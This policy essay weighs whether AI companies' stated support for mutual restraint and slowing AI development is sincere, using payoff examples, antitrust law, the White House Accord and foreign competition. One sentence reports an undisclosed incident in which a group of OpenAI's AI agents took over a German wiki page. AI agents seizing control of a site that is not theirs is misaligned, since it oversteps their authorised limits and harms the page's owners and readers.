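In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company would make this promise only if it cared more about safety than about winning, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and has good values, so it can keep competing without openly breaking its word.

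Later policies let companies lower their standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception.

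These clauses could come from a company that wants mutual restraint but fears holding back alone, or from one looking for a way out of its promises. To show that it wants mutual restraint, a company would also need to commit in its policy to stricter safeguards or a slower pace once its rivals accepted the same. Anthropic's June offer comes closest, but Anthropic says only that it "expects" it would slow down, and the offer depends on verification that does not yet exist.

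It is hard to establish whether companies have kept earlier promises. OpenAI had pledged to pause development of any model that reached the "critical" level of risk until it could build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face attack may have reached that level, which OpenAI did not confirm. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI itself rated as critical, because of its hacking abilities, and the company released it after tightening internal security. OpenAI may have kept its pledge by building adequate controls first, but outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the controls and judged whether they were adequate.

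OpenAI's record on reporting incidents is weaker. Days before it asked Congress to require incident reports, evidence emerged that it had failed to disclose another incident, in which a group of its AI agents took over a German wiki page. A company might stay silent because it is in a cheating problem, where it wants a rule that binds everyone but gains by not reporting until there is one, or because it doesn't want the rule at all.

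### Three explanations for the same words

The companies may want mutual restraint but fear falling behind if they act alone. They may want rules that burden other companies more than themselves. Or they may support limits they don't expect anyone to impose.

Several facts suggest that developers have a real interest in shared rules. After the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, an unrestrained race looks worse for every developer, because one of them could lose its customers or its freedom to operate after the next attack. The government had also begun to intervene unpredictably. Nolan reports that it suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The companies may therefore prefer shared rules to the interference they already face, even if they are not especially afraid of AI. That interest would still be mutual, but it could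 disappear under a president who left them alone.

The suspicion that companies want rules in order to hurt competitors is called the regulatory-capture argument. Suppose annual audits cost every developer 2, and small rivals that can't afford them close, so a large company gains customers worth 5 to it. The large company is better off by 3 even if the audits prevent no accidents. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would help such a company even more, because competitors that publish their model weights cannot comply.

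A limit on speed is harder to explain this way, since it would mainly restrict the largest developers, but it could still benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. The benefit to the leader explains Anthropic's support better than Altman's, since his company would be agreeing to stay behind.

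A critic quoted by Willison (2026) proposed a test of the leader's sincerity. To pass, the company with the best model would have to stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access to it. The critic thought this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power, but a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the frontier would advance under a different leader. The test also requires the leader to hold back alone (CD), so a company could fail it and still sincerely want everyone to hold back (CC).

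It is plausible that the companies' support was cheap talk. The signatories asked for help from Washington, which was unlikely to act because the president opposes slowing down, so their employers could endorse the request without expecting to give anything up soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both filed confidentially to go public, and a real limit could make their shares less attractive. Altman raised the idea with his staff as well as with reporters, but he would have known that remarks at a company-wide meeting might leak.

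Some employees have given up more than their companies have. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July statement, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but not of what either company would accept.

The best explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for outside evaluators and legally required tests is that they really want them, perhaps partly because the requirements would burden smaller rivals. On limiting the speed of AI development, the record fits companies that want a limit and companies that only say they do almost equally well, because no company has yet had to give up anything substantial in exchange for a rival's restraint.

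### Conduct that would tell the explanations apart

An analyst could learn more from how companies act when support for limits becomes expensive.

| Conduct | Wants mutual restraint | Wants to burden rivals | Only talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for verification tools that any developer can use | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Lets inspectors measure its training and publish the results | Likely | Only if rivals must do the same | Unlikely |
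| Backs a limit that exempts small developers | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, until it might pass |
| Signs a pledge that binds once named rivals sign | Likely | Only if it hurts rivals more | Likely, if a rival is sure to refuse |

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could provide evidence of the second kind if they could report how much computing power each training run used, as well as check safety procedures. Those reports would expose a secret race early and shorten the detection lag on which Fudenberg and Koh's results depend, so a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to keep the evaluators out. If they checked only safety procedures, a company could admit them and race as fast as before.

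A conditional pledge means that no company has to hold back alone, but it is an imperfect test of whether a company wants limits, because signing doesn't restrict the company unless the pledge takes effect. Suppose a company that prefers to race gains 1 point from good publicity by signing and loses 4 points if the pledge becomes binding. It will sign as long as it thinks the chance of everyone else signing is below 25 per cent. Early signatures may therefore show little about what companies prefer, while the last company to sign knows that its signature will bind everyone, including itself.

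On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate it jointly and third parties would verify it. A company that wanted shared limits could respond by publishing a draft with a specific limit, the inspections it would accept and the rivals that would have to join. If several companies published incompatible drafts, the obstacle would be a dispute over terms. If a company kept praising the idea but never named terms, the case that its support is cheap talk would be stronger.

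### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Even companies that all want a limit may be afraid to agree on one. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that harm customers, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like such an agreement. Askell and colleagues explain that the law exists because customers can benefit when companies fail to cooperate. In a price war, for example, the companies face a cheating problem, but their customers benefit.

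Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The government would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit makes the companies' later conduct harder to interpret, because a company that stops talking about limits may have lost interest or may be following its lawyers' advice.

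The legal risk can make a shared interest look like a deadlock. Suppose a joint limit would be worth 3 to each company, but each sees a 20 per cent chance of having to pay damages of 20. The expected cost of signing is 4, so nobody signs. If legal protection cut the chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost would fall to 1 and each company would gain 2 by signing. Better inspections or more trust between the companies would not remove this kind of obstacle, because it comes from the law rather than from competition between them.

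Experts disagree about the remedy. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would give companies more certainty, but they might use it to protect their profits. Guidance is easier to withdraw if companies abuse it, but it would not stop private customers from suing. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since given informal protection to standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability.

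Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want limits. Even without a waiver, a company can admit evaluators, pay for research on verification, and ask Congress to impose the same limit on everyone. American law generally allows competitors to lobby for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. A company that blames antitrust law but takes none of these steps is probably not held back by it.

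### What the White House Accord tests

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

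The accord mostly records what some of the six were already doing. Seventeen days before it was signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had taken part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents earlier in the year. Nvidia's signature may be more informative, because the company sells the chips that a race requires, but an audit does not limit how many it can sell.

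Refusing a president who can suspend a company's products is also risky. Suppose a company is as likely to want shared limits as not, and that 95 per cent of companies that want them would sign, as would 85 per cent of those that don't want them. A signature would then lower the chance that the company doesn't want shared limits only from 50 to 47 per cent.

The accord could become a better test once its remaining details are settled. Companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards, so they could still object if the standards turn out to be demanding. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. An analyst should watch whether auditors can see unreleased models, whether they can publish bad findings, and whether a company delays a release because of such findings.

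Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary checks work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful penalties. If the White House attached penalties to its standards, the companies' continued support would be stronger evidence of their willingness to accept them than their signatures are.

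### Competitors outside the United States

An agreement among American companies would not restrain Chinese ones. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made up 98 per cent of the people who signed the July statement on the day it launched. Anthropic has offered to stop only if companies in several countries stop under the same conditions, and has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

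American companies may therefore share an interest in a worldwide limit but be deadlocked over a purely American one. Suppose each company values the current race at 4, a slowdown that Chinese developers join at 6, and a purely American slowdown at 2. The American companies would prefer to slow down together only if they thought the Chinese developers were more than 50 per cent likely to join. If an American slowdown also held back Chinese developers that copy American models, a purely American slowdown might be worth 3.5 instead of 2, and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.
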